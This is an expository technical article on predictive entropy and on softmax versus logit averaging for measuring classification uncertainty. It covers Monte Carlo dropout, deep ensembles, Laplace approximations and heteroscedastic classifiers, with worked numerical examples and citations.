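# Predictive entropy and softmax averaging as measures of classification uncertainty

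## Class probabilities, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

Predictive entropy measures how uncertain a classifier is about a particular input. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "fox" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters (the weights), which training tunes until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Predictive entropy is used with networks that have some randomness, so that their output changes a little each time they run on the same input. The user runs the network several times, converts each output into probabilities, averages the probabilities, and computes the Shannon entropy of the average. Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory, is zero when one class has all the probability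 and grows as the probability spreads over more classes.

A company can send inputs with high predictive entropy to a person, or collect more training data like them. These responses suit different situations. More data helps when the network has seen too few examples of something, but it doesn't help classify a photograph so blurred that nobody could say what it shows. Much of the research on predictive entropy concerns whether it, or some part of it, can be used to distinguish the two situations.

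### Logits and the softmax

The last layer of a classifying network outputs one real number per class. These unnormalised scores, the logits, can be negative or larger than one, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function makes probabilities of them. With $C$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k}}.$$

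The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Suppose a network outputs the logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox. Their exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The logits 102, 101 and 100 give the same three probabilities as 2, 1 and 0 because the common factor cancels, and a class whose logit is one higher than another's is always 2.718 times as probable. Scaling up the differences sharpens the forecast. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability of cat from 0.665 to 0.867. Since an exponential is never zero, the softmax of finite logits never gives any class a probability of exactly zero or one.

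These probabilities come from one setting of the network's weights, so they leave out any doubt about whether that setting is the right one. The tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) explains that standard training looks for a single value for each weight and discards all the other settings, some of which may fit the training examples about as well. For example, training the same network twice on the same data gives close but not identical results because the starting weights are random (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

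On ordinary photographs the two networks may differ too little to notice. On an unusual one, the first might output the logits 2, 1 and 0 and the second 1, 2 and 0. The first then gives cat a probability of 0.665, and the second gives dog the same probability. A user who has only the first network sees a moderately confident "cat" and cannot tell from that output that an equally good network would have favoured "dog".

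Kendall and Gal (2017) write in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* that the normalised scores of deep classifiers "do not necessarily capture model uncertainty". A classifier can also give a wrong label a high score. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two test photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabelled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83.14% and the other as "stone wall" with 87.63%.

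### Shannon entropy

Three probabilities are easy enough to look at, but a user who wants to rank ten thousand photographs by uncertainty needs one number for each. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory, asked what a measure of uncertainty about an outcome ought to look like and set three requirements. It should change continuously with the probabilities. When all outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with their number. And if someone breaks a choice into two successive choices, the uncertainty of the whole should equal the weighted sum of the uncertainties of the parts. Shannon proved that only one formula meets all three, up to a constant that sets the unit:

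$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c,$$

where a class with probability zero contributes nothing. The quantity $-\log p_c$ is large for an improbable outcome and zero for a certain one, so it works as a measure of how surprising the outcome would be. Entropy is the average surprise that the forecaster should expect.

The third requirement is the least obvious, and Shannon illustrates it with three outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among all three at once, or first choose between the first outcome and the other two (an even choice) and then, half of the time, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. With natural logarithms, the entropy of the single choice is 1.011. The two-stage calculation adds 0.693 for the even choice to half of 0.637 for the second choice, which also gives 1.011. Shannon thought the theorem lent his definition some plausibility,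 but that the real justification would lie in what followed from the definition.

The base of the logarithm sets the unit of entropy. Base 2 gives bits, and natural logarithms give what Shannon called natural units, now usually called nats. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, which equals 0.693 nats. For three classes, the entropies of the certain forecast, the skewed forecast from the logits 2, 1 and 0, and the uniform forecast are as follows.

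| Forecast | Probabilities | Calculation | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1, 0, 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Skewed | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.271 + 0.344 + 0.217 | 0.832 |
| Uniform | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.366 + 0.366 + 0.366 | 1.099 |

Entropy is zero only when one class has all the probability, and it is highest, at $\ln C$, only when all classes are equally probable. Shifting probability between two classes so that their probabilities become more equal raises it. Because the maximum depends on the number of classes, a raw value means little without that number. An entropy of 1 nat is close to the maximum of 1.099 for three classes but far below the maximum of 6.908 for a thousand. The exponential of the entropy is sometimes easier to interpret. For the skewed forecast it is 2.30, so the forecast is about as uncertain as an even choice among 2.3 classes.

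Entropy depends only on the values of the probabilities, not on which class holds which probability or whether the favoured class is correct. A model can be entirely certain of a wrong prediction, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) points out, and the entropy is then zero. The entropy of one softmax output also leaves out uncertainty about the weights. The two networks that favoured "cat" and "dog" for the same photograph each have an entropy of 0.832 nats, and each would have the same entropy if the other had agreed with it.

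### A fair coin and an unexamined one

Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has either two heads or two tails, but we don't know which and have no reason to think either is more likely. A sensible forecaster gives heads a probability of one half on the first toss of either coin, so the entropy of the forecast is 0.693 nats in both cases.

Suppose each coin is tossed once. If the second coin lands heads, it must have two heads, so the forecast for every later toss is heads with certainty and the entropy is zero. Tossing the fair coin doesn't improve its forecast, which is still one half after a thousand more tosses, with an entropy of 0.693 nats.

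The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the outcome given the input, and more training data would not remove it. The uncertainty about the unexamined coin is epistemic, meaning that it comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of the flip, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

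Most real cases involve both kinds of uncertainty. The outcome of tossing a bent coin is uncertain partly because the coin's bias is unknown, but it would still be uncertain if the bias were known. Repeated tosses reduce only the uncertainty about the bias, and they do so slowly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the error in the estimated bias shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses, so for a nearly fair coin the typical error is about five percentage points after 100 tosses and half a point after 10,000.

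For a classifier, the true class probabilities of an input correspond to the coin's bias. Valdenegro-Toro lists noisy sensors and disagreement among the people who label the data as sources of aleatoric uncertainty. The example given for epistemic uncertainty is a training set with 100 dogs and one cat. The network fails on many cats, and more cat pictures would fix that. Kendall and Gal estimated both kinds of uncertainty for each pixel of street scenes, using a network that labels pixels as road, car, footpath and so on. Their aleatoric estimate rose along object edges and far from the camera, while their epistemic estimate rose in parts of the scene that were hard to interpret. In one scene, the network missed a footpath, and only the epistemic estimate rose there.

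Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on what the forecaster can observe. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a coin toss. Without measurements of the throw, the best forecast is a probability of one half, and the uncertainty is aleatoric. With those measurements, mechanics determines how the coin will land, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the mechanics, which data can fix. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example for a classifier, in which two classes overlap when the model sees one feature of each input but are completely separated when it sees a second. The second feature removes the aleatoric uncertainty but makes the model harder to fit, so epistemic uncertainty grows if the amount of data stays the same. "More data" in the two definitions therefore means more examples with the same input features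 and the same family of models.

The two labels are thus a convention. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) say this about the division of predictive entropy in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. Researchers dispute whether the convention is sound, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) is among the papers that criticize it.

### Sample, average, take the entropy

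A network with fixed weights gives the same logits every time it runs on the same photograph, so its output cannot show how much the logits would change under other plausible weights. A stochastic neural network can show this because its weights, internal units or logits are random draws, which makes its output for a fixed input random. Jospin and colleagues treat the draws as many possible models, each with some probability. The user compares the models' predictions, and uncertainty is low where they agree and high where they disagree. Methods for obtaining the draws include Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units on every run, and ensembles of separately trained networks, each of which supplies one prediction.

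The method that the following sections examine has three steps.

1. Sample. Run the network $S$ times on the same input. Run number $s$ gives a set of logits $z^{(s)}$, and the softmax turns them into class probabilities $p^{(s)}$.
2. Average. For each class, take the mean of its probability over the runs:

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_c^{(s)}.$$

3. Take the entropy of the averaged prediction:

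$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c.$$

Kendall and Gal give this recipe for networks that use dropout, but the arithmetic does not depend on dropout being the source of randomness. The class with the largest averaged probability is the prediction. The entropy in the third step is the predictive entropy, which many authors call total uncertainty because they take it to cover both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

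## Where the distribution over logits comes from

A network's logits can vary between runs for two reasons. The user may be unsure which weights are right and try several settings, in which case the uncertainty is epistemic. Or the network may output a spread for its logits because it has learned that the labels for such inputs are unreliable, in which case the uncertainty is aleatoric. The sample-and-average recipe works in both cases.

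### Doubt about the weights

Bayesian statistics treats the unknown weights $w$ as a random quantity. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weight settings chosen before seeing any data. The training data $D$ turn the prior into the posterior $p(w \mid D)$, which favours the settings that explain the data well. The predicted probability of class $c$ for an input $x$ is the average of the softmax output over all weight settings, weighted by the posterior:

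$$p(y=c \mid x, D) = \int \mathrm{softmax}\big(f^{w}(x)\big)_c \; p(w \mid D)\, dw,$$

where $f^{w}(x)$ is the vector of logits that the network outputs with weights $w$. As the data set grows without limit, the posterior concentrates and, as Gillis and Trappenberg put it, epistemic uncertainty vanishes.

Nobody can compute this integral or the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, because Bayes' rule divides by another integral over all weight settings. The usual approach is to draw weight settings from a simpler distribution $q(w)$ that approximates the posterior, then average the softmax outputs over the draws. More draws reduce the sampling error in the average, but they don't correct the error from a $q$ that approximates the posterior poorly. Methods for estimating uncertainty differ mainly in their choice of $q$.

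*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) illustrates why the integral is worth approximating with a sketch of a two-class problem. The training inputs all lie within one interval, and another point lies far outside it. A single fitted function, extended to the distant point, takes such an extreme value that the softmax gives class 1 a probability of 1. A distribution over functions spreads out away from the data, so passing all of it through the softmax gives a wide range of probabilities.

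As an invented example, suppose five functions fit the training data equally well, and at the distant point they put the logit of class 1 ahead of the other logit by 20, 12, 8, 2 and −2. The middle function alone gives class 1 a probability of 0.9997. The average over all five is 0.80, because the last two functions give class 1 probabilities of only 0.88 and 0.12.

### Variational networks and Monte Carlo dropout

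Variational inference is a way of choosing $q$ by training. The user picks a family of distributions that is easy to sample from, then adjusts its parameters to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to the posterior, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The posterior is unknown, but minimising this divergence is equivalent to maximising

$$\int q(w) \log p(Y \mid X, w)\, dw \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big),$$

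where $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels. The integral rewards weights that explain the labels, and the KL term penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior. Each new example adds to the integral but not to the penalty, so a $q$ with an adjustable width tends to narrow as data accumulate.

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, which learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The distribution is typically a Gaussian with its own mean and width, and Gillis and Trappenberg note that this doubles the number of parameters to learn. Each run of the network draws a new value for every weight. The usual version also treats the weights as independent and settles around a single mode of the posterior, a region of good weight settings. Large networks have many modes, separated by settings that fit badly, so samples from one mode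 miss the disagreement between networks that have found different solutions.

Monte Carlo dropout avoids the extra parameters. Dropout is a training technique that keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Standard practice switches it off at test time and scales the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout before every weight layer amounts to variational inference in a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a distribution directly on functions. A sample from the distribution $q$ is the learned weight matrices with randomly chosen columns set to zero. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) worked out the classification case in a separate appendix, where the objective reduces to the ordinary softmax loss with a random dropout mask for each example, plus the usual penalty on large weights. A network already trained with dropout therefore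 needs no further training, and the user runs it several times with dropout left on.

To see what the samples look like on real images, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, a small image-recognition network, on the MNIST handwritten digits, with dropout of probability 0.5 before the last layer. They rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps to make 12 images and ran the network 100 times on each. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7.

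For the upright digit, the 100 logits for class 1 were well separated from those for the other classes, so every run gave the same confident answer. Around the middle of the rotation, the logits of different classes overlapped. The probability of the winning class, 5, ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 1 depending on which units dropout had removed, so a single run could have returned "5" with near certainty. Gal and Ghahramani suggest asking a person to label such inputs, and they mention predictive entropy as one way to measure the uncertainty.

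The experiment shows the mechanism on a single digit and does not measure how often high uncertainty goes with mistakes. The theory assumes dropout before every weight layer, but in the experiment only the last layer was random, so all 100 runs shared the same features, the internal description of the image that the earlier layers compute.

It is less settled whether the spread grows far from the data, as it does in the sketch. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks of 1,024 units per layer on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolated. The spread grew in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, but stayed bounded in networks with tanh units, whose output levels off.

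Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, got a different result with ReLU networks of two 32-unit layers. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network, whose weights they sampled from the posterior by a slower but more accurate method, both became less certain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout network's predictions had about the same spread everywhere, though the spread came closer to the Bayesian pattern when they combined networks trained from different random starts. These were regression problems, but a logit, like a regression output, is an unrestricted number, so the same weakness could affect classifiers. The networks in the two studies differ greatly in size, and neither study tested whether that explains the disagreement.

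Treating dropout as sampling from a posterior is also questionable in principle, because a posterior has to depend on the training data and users often fix the dropout rate in advance. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, argue that it is then more plausible to interpret dropout as an average over many networks that share parameters. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the rate sets both how strongly dropout regularizes the network and how large the resulting uncertainty is. Like Bayes by Backprop, dropout stays near one mode of the posterior.

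### Deep ensembles and the last-layer Laplace approximation

As an alternative, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed training several networks separately, five by default, and averaging their probabilities with equal weight. Each network starts from different random weights and processes the data in a different order. Every network gets the full training set, because training each one on a random resample made the results worse. A resample of the same size drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

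Separately trained networks tend to end up in different modes, so an ensemble captures disagreement between modes that dropout and Bayes by Backprop miss. But each network is a single point, so the ensemble has no samples from the region around it, and five points are a small sample. The procedure is also not designed to approximate the posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues contrast Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one of the candidate models is true and gradually singles it out, with an ensemble, which combines models and may do better when none of them is true. Later researchers have nevertheless interpreted ensembles as a rough form of Bayesian averaging over several modes. An ensemble of five requires five times the training, storage and computation of one network.

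The last-layer Laplace approximation needs much less computation. It places a Gaussian distribution over only the last-layer weights of a trained network, centred on their trained values. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the loss curves more sharply, because small weight changes there worsen the fit more. The user computes an input's features once and then draws a set of last-layer weights for each sample of the logits.

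Making the weights of one layer random is enough to prevent a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 1 far from the training data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved this for Gaussian distributions over the weights in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. The two-class case shows why. Let $\phi$ be the vector of the last layer's input features, and let $w \cdot \phi$ be the difference between the two logits. If $w$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, this difference has mean $\mu \cdot \phi$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi}$. Far from the data, moving further in the same direction scales up a ReLU network's features roughly in proportion to the distance.

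As the features are scaled up, one class's lead over the other grows. With fixed weights, its softmax probability therefore approaches 1. With random weights, the mean and standard deviation of the lead grow together, so the share of draws in which the class leads stays the same. If the mean lead equals one standard deviation, about 84% of the draws favour the class with near certainty and the rest favour the other, so the averaged probability settles near 0.84. In general, the average stays away from 1 but need not fall to one half. The method treats the features as certain, so it misses cases where the earlier layers have learned the wrong features, and it describes only one mode of the posterior over the weights.

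### Noise that the network learns

With fixed weights there can still be a distribution over logits, if the network outputs one. The idea comes from regression. A network can predict both a value $f(x)$ and a variance $\sigma(x)^2$, and train on the loss

$$\frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma(x)^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma(x)^2 .$$

A large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong prediction, but the logarithm adds a penalty that grows with the variance. The network learns, without labels for the noise, to predict a high variance where its errors are persistently large. Kendall and Gal call this effect learned loss attenuation because unreliable examples have less influence on training.

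They adapted it to classification by having the network output a mean $f_c(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_c(x)$ for the logit of each class $c$. Training has three steps.

1. Draw noise $\epsilon^{(s)}$ from a standard Gaussian, independently for each class, and form the noisy logits $z^{(s)} = f(x) + \sigma(x) \odot \epsilon^{(s)}$, where $\odot$ multiplies class by class.
2. Pass each of the $S$ noisy logit vectors through the softmax.
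3. Average the probabilities of the observed class $y$ and take the logarithm. The loss for the example is

$$-\log \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{softmax}\big(z^{(s)}\big)_{y}.$$

Sampling is necessary because the average of a softmax over Gaussian logits has no known closed form. It takes little compute, since the network runs once and only the last step repeats. Such models are called heteroscedastic classifiers because the size of the noise depends on the input.

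An example shows the attenuation. A network gives class A a logit of 4 and class B a logit of 0. Noise then changes A's lead from 4 to either 8 or 0, with equal probability.

| Observed label | Probability of the label, no noise | Loss, no noise | Probability of the label, with noise | Loss, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.982 | 0.02 | 0.750 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.018 | 4.02 | 0.250 | 1.39 |

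Noise greatly reduces the loss on a surprising label and slightly raises the loss on an expected one. In this example, it lowers the average loss once more than about 9% of the labels for such inputs are B. Noise also weakens the influence of a surprising label on the weights. *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (2023) derives the gradient of this loss and finds that it gives more weight to noise draws in which the observed label is more probable. In the example above, a label of B produces a gradient of magnitude 0.50 on B's logit instead of 0.98.

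However, the network can reach the same loss without noise, because the loss depends on the noise only through the averaged probability. For example, logits of 1.1 and 0 with no noise give the same probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Kendall and Gal call heteroscedastic classifiers "peculiar models" because every classifier already has uncertainty that depends on the input. Any benefit therefore has to come from how noise changes training, or from a network learning a spread more easily than it learns to bring its logits closer together.

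Kendall and Gal tested the idea on their pixel-labelling networks. They scored the networks by intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions of a class overlap, divided by the total area the two regions cover, averaged over classes.

| Model | CamVid street scenes (11 classes) | NYUv2 indoor scenes (40 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1 | 36.5 |
| With logit noise | 67.4 | 37.1 |
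| With Monte Carlo dropout | 67.2 | 36.7 |
| With both | 67.5 | 37.3 |

Combining the two methods set a record score on CamVid in 2017, but the gains are small. The whole improvement on CamVid was 0.4 points, while Kendall and Gal's reimplementation of the baseline differed from the originally published score by 0.2 points. Logit noise added almost nothing to the running time, but 50 dropout samples could make the network 50 times slower.

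*A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) interprets the noise through a model in which every class has a hidden score, random noise is added to each score, and the label is the class with the highest total. If the noise is independent and follows the same Gumbel distribution for every class, the softmax gives the label probabilities exactly. An ordinary softmax classifier therefore corresponds to a model with noise of a fixed size, while a heteroscedastic classifier lets the size vary with the class and the input. For other noise distributions, the softmax is only a smooth approximation to picking the highest score. Dividing the logits by a small temperature makes the approximation more accurate but the sampled average more variable.

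Kendall and Gal's noise is independent between classes. *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (2021) replaced it with noise that can be correlated. Human labellers find many dog breeds in the ImageNet photo collection hard to tell apart, and correlated noise can shift probability between two similar breeds without affecting unrelated classes. A full covariance matrix has one entry for each pair of classes, or 876 million entries per image for a data set with 29,593 classes. The practical version combines a separate variance for each class with a few shared directions along which many logits move together.

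Even that grows with the number of classes. *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers* (Collier, Jenatton and colleagues, 2023) instead adds the noise to the features just before the last layer, and the existing last-layer weights turn it into correlated logit noise. On a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, the older method improved top-1 accuracy by 1.4% with 88% more parameters, and the new one improved it by 2.4% with 8% more.

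### Weight samples outside, noise samples inside

Nothing prevents a network from having both kinds of randomness. The predictive distribution then has a double integral, over weights and over noise, and a nested average approximates it:

$$\bar p_c = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{softmax}\Big(f^{w_s}(x) + \sigma^{w_s}(x)\odot\epsilon^{(s,m)}\Big)_c .$$

The outer sum runs over $S$ weight settings, such as dropout masks or ensemble members. For each setting, the inner sum runs over $M$ draws of the noise that the network predicts with those weights. Since a new weight setting usually requires another run of the network and a new noise draw does not, $M$ can be much larger than $S$.

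*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (Fortuin, Collier and colleagues, 2021) estimates the same double integral with a single sum. Its model, HetSNGP, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so that uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data, and adds correlated noise to the logits. Each sample combines one draw of the last-layer weights with one draw of the noise, so a user who keeps only the final logits can't tell how much of their spread came from each source. The nested version keeps the noise draws for each weight setting together, which makes it possible to split the variance of the logits by source.

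The averaged prediction doesn't show where the distribution over logits came from. Suppose one user has two equally plausible networks, one with logits (2, 0) and the other with logits (0, 2). Another user has a single network whose learned noise produces the same two logit vectors equally often. Both users get an average probability of one half for each class. With more data, the first user may find that one of the networks was wrong, and the forecast would then move to 0.88 for one class. If the second user's network is right, the labels are evenly split between the classes, and more data will leave the forecast at one half.

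Training also treats the two spreads differently. Variational training averages the logarithm of the label's probability over weight samples, so it scores each sampled network separately. Training with logit noise averages the probability over draws before taking the logarithm, so it scores the draws together. For label B in the example above, the loss was 4.02 without any spread. With the two noisy draws, it falls to 1.39 if the logarithm is taken after averaging, but rises to 4.35 if it is taken before. A spread over weights always lowers the average log probability of the labels, and it remains after training only because the KL term holds $q$ near the prior. A spread from logit noise remains because it reduces the loss on the labels.

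Once the samples exist, it is easy to lose track of where they came from. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) groups dropout, ensembles, Laplace approximations and heteroscedastic classifiers as methods that provide a second-order distribution, meaning a probability distribution over class-probability vectors. The grouping is arithmetically sound, but a reader needs to know which method produced a wide second-order distribution before interpreting its width as a lack of knowledge.

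## Averaging softmax outputs

The standard way to combine $S$ sets of logits for an input, whether from dropout, an ensemble or learned noise, is to apply the softmax to each set and average the probabilities. Some researchers instead average the logits and apply the softmax once, which is just as easy to program but can favour a different class.

### Computing the average

A program that applies the softmax formula directly fails on large logits. For the logits 102, 101 and 100, it must compute $e^{102}$, about $2 \times 10^{44}$, but the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks can't represent numbers above about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The program then divides infinity by infinity instead of getting 0.665 for the first class. Very small probabilities also cause errors, because any below about $10^{-45}$ become zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which corrupts any later calculation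 that uses it.

Programs therefore work with the logarithms of the probabilities and use the log-sum-exp function,

$$\mathrm{LSE}(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \log \sum_{i} e^{a_i} = a_{\max} + \log \sum_{i} e^{a_i - a_{\max}}.$$

The right-hand form is safe because its largest exponent is zero. For one input, the calculation has four steps.

1. Obtain the logits $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(S)}$.
2. Within each sample, subtract the log-sum-exp over the classes: $\log p_c^{(s)} = z_c^{(s)} - \mathrm{LSE}_k\big(z_k^{(s)}\big)$.
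3. Within each class, take the log-sum-exp over the samples: $\log \bar p_c = \mathrm{LSE}_s\big(\log p_c^{(s)}\big) - \log S$.
4. Predict the class with the largest $\log \bar p_c$, and exponentiate to get the probabilities.

If two samples give a class the log probabilities −200 and −202, step 3 returns −200.57, although $e^{-200}$ is too small to represent in 32-bit floating point.

Valdenegro-Toro calls this procedure the sampling softmax, and it is still in use. *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction* (2026) applies it to a version of HetSNGP that predicts where a particle accelerator keeps its beam stable. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) averages 1,000 samples for each tissue image. The second application has two classes, so the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$,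 of the difference between the two logits.

### Three samples, two answers

Suppose three samples for one photograph give classes A and B the logits (6, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 2).

| | Logits | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 6, 0 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Sample 2 | 0, 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Sample 3 | 0, 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Averaged prediction | | 0.412 | 0.588 |
| Logit averaging | 2, 1.333 | 0.661 | 0.339 |

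The averaged prediction favours B, and logit averaging favours A.

The averaged prediction is an arithmetic mean of probabilities. Logit averaging gives a geometric mean, rescaled to add up to one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(\bar z)_c = \frac{g_c}{\sum_k g_k}, \qquad g_c = \Big(\prod_{s=1}^{S} p_c^{(s)}\Big)^{1/S}.$$

This holds because adding logits multiplies their exponentials. Each $p_c^{(s)}$ is $e^{z_c^{(s)}}$ divided by a sum that is the same for every class, so these sums cancel in the final division. In the example, the geometric means are 0.242 for A and 0.124 for B. Dividing each by their total of 0.366 gives 0.661 and 0.339.

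A geometric mean is small if any one of its factors is close to zero. Sample 1 gives B a probability of only 0.0025, which outweighs the two samples that give B 0.881. A single sample can move the arithmetic mean of probabilities by at most $1/S$, but it can move the mean logit by any amount. If the logits of sample 1 were (60, 0), averaging the probabilities would raise the prediction for A only from 0.412 to 0.413, while averaging the logits would put it within a hundred-millionth of 1.

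If exactly one of the three samples gives the true class probabilities, and each is equally likely to be that one, then the probability of B is the plain average, 0.588. The posterior integral in the previous section is an average of this kind. With samples from the posterior, the averaged prediction approaches the integral as $S$ grows, while logit averaging approaches a different value. Networks with learned logit noise are also trained on averaged probabilities, so it is natural to use the same average at test time.

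In some models, averaging logits cancels the effect of sampling. Learned noise and the last-layer Laplace approximation both spread the logits symmetrically around the values that the network outputs without randomness, so the mean of many draws gives the ordinary network's forecast. The same happens when dropout acts only before the last layer, because the ordinary test-time network, with its scaled weights, already outputs the mean logits.

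### Log loss under the two rules

Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the observed class $y$. Neither rule ever has a higher log loss than the samples have on average. For the averaged prediction, this follows from the convexity of $-\log$, since a convex function of a mean is at most the mean of the function:

$$-\log \frac{1}{S}\sum_s p_y^{(s)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s -\log p_y^{(s)}.$$

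For logit averaging, write $G = \sum_k g_k$ for the sum of the geometric means. Then

$$-\log \frac{g_y}{G} \;=\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s -\log p_y^{(s)} \;+\; \log G.$$

A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the arithmetic means of the class probabilities add up to one. So $G$ is at most one, and $\log G$ is zero or negative. (The same result follows from the convexity of the log-sum-exp function in the logits.)

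| Observed class | Mean loss of the three samples | Loss of the averaged prediction | Loss with logit averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.419 | 0.887 | 0.414 |
| B | 2.085 | 0.531 | 1.081 |

Logit averaging gives a loss 1.004 below the mean loss whichever class occurs, because $G$ doesn't depend on the label. Softmax averaging gives a loss 0.532 below the mean loss if the class is A and 1.554 below it if the class is B. If the true probability of B is 0.588, the expected loss is 0.678 for softmax averaging and 0.806 for logit averaging.

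The inequality compares each rule's loss with the samples' average loss, so a single sample can still do better. If the class is A, for example, sample 1 has a loss of 0.002, far lower than either rule's. The inequality also doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the class is B, two of the three samples favour the right class, but logit averaging favours the wrong one.

### Experiments on the two rules

In *The impact of averaging logits over probabilities on ensembles of neural networks*, Njieutcheu Tassi, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2022) compared the rules on three image data sets, using ensembles of five networks, Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs, and a combination of the two. Some networks were trained with strong regularisation (heavy dropout and distorted images), which left them underconfident, meaning that their average confidence (the probability of the predicted class) was lower than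 their accuracy. Other networks were trained with weak regularisation and were overconfident.

The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. In each cell, the first number is for averaged probabilities and the second for averaged logits.

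| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error (%) | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, underconfident | 85.4 / 85.4 | 73.4 / 80.0 | 12.0 / 5.4 | 0.521 / 0.466 |
| Ensemble, underconfident | 89.5 / 89.6 | 84.3 / 88.0 | 5.2 / 2.5 | 0.347 / 0.328 |
| Ensemble, overconfident | 88.7 / 88.9 | 89.4 / 96.2 | 3.0 / 7.4 | 0.407 / 0.542 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the two rules rarely predicted different classes on ordinary test images. Logit averaging raised confidence in every case, which helped the underconfident models and hurt the overconfident one.

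Simple inequalities explain much of this pattern. The largest averaged probability can't exceed the mean of the samples' largest probabilities. In the three-sample example, the averaged prediction's confidence is 0.588, while the samples' mean confidence is 0.920. Averaging probabilities therefore lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged, which helps correct overconfident networks but makes underconfident ones worse. With two classes and samples that all favour the same one, logit averaging is at least as confident as probability averaging, because the sigmoid curve flattens as the favoured class's logit lead grows. When samples disagree, logit averaging can be less confident. If sample 1 had the logits (4, 0) instead of (6, 0), logit averaging would give both classes 0.5, while probability averaging would give B 0.593.

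The gain in calibration is a weak reason to average logits, because a user can also correct confidence by temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out examples. Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues left open whether their findings would hold after this correction.

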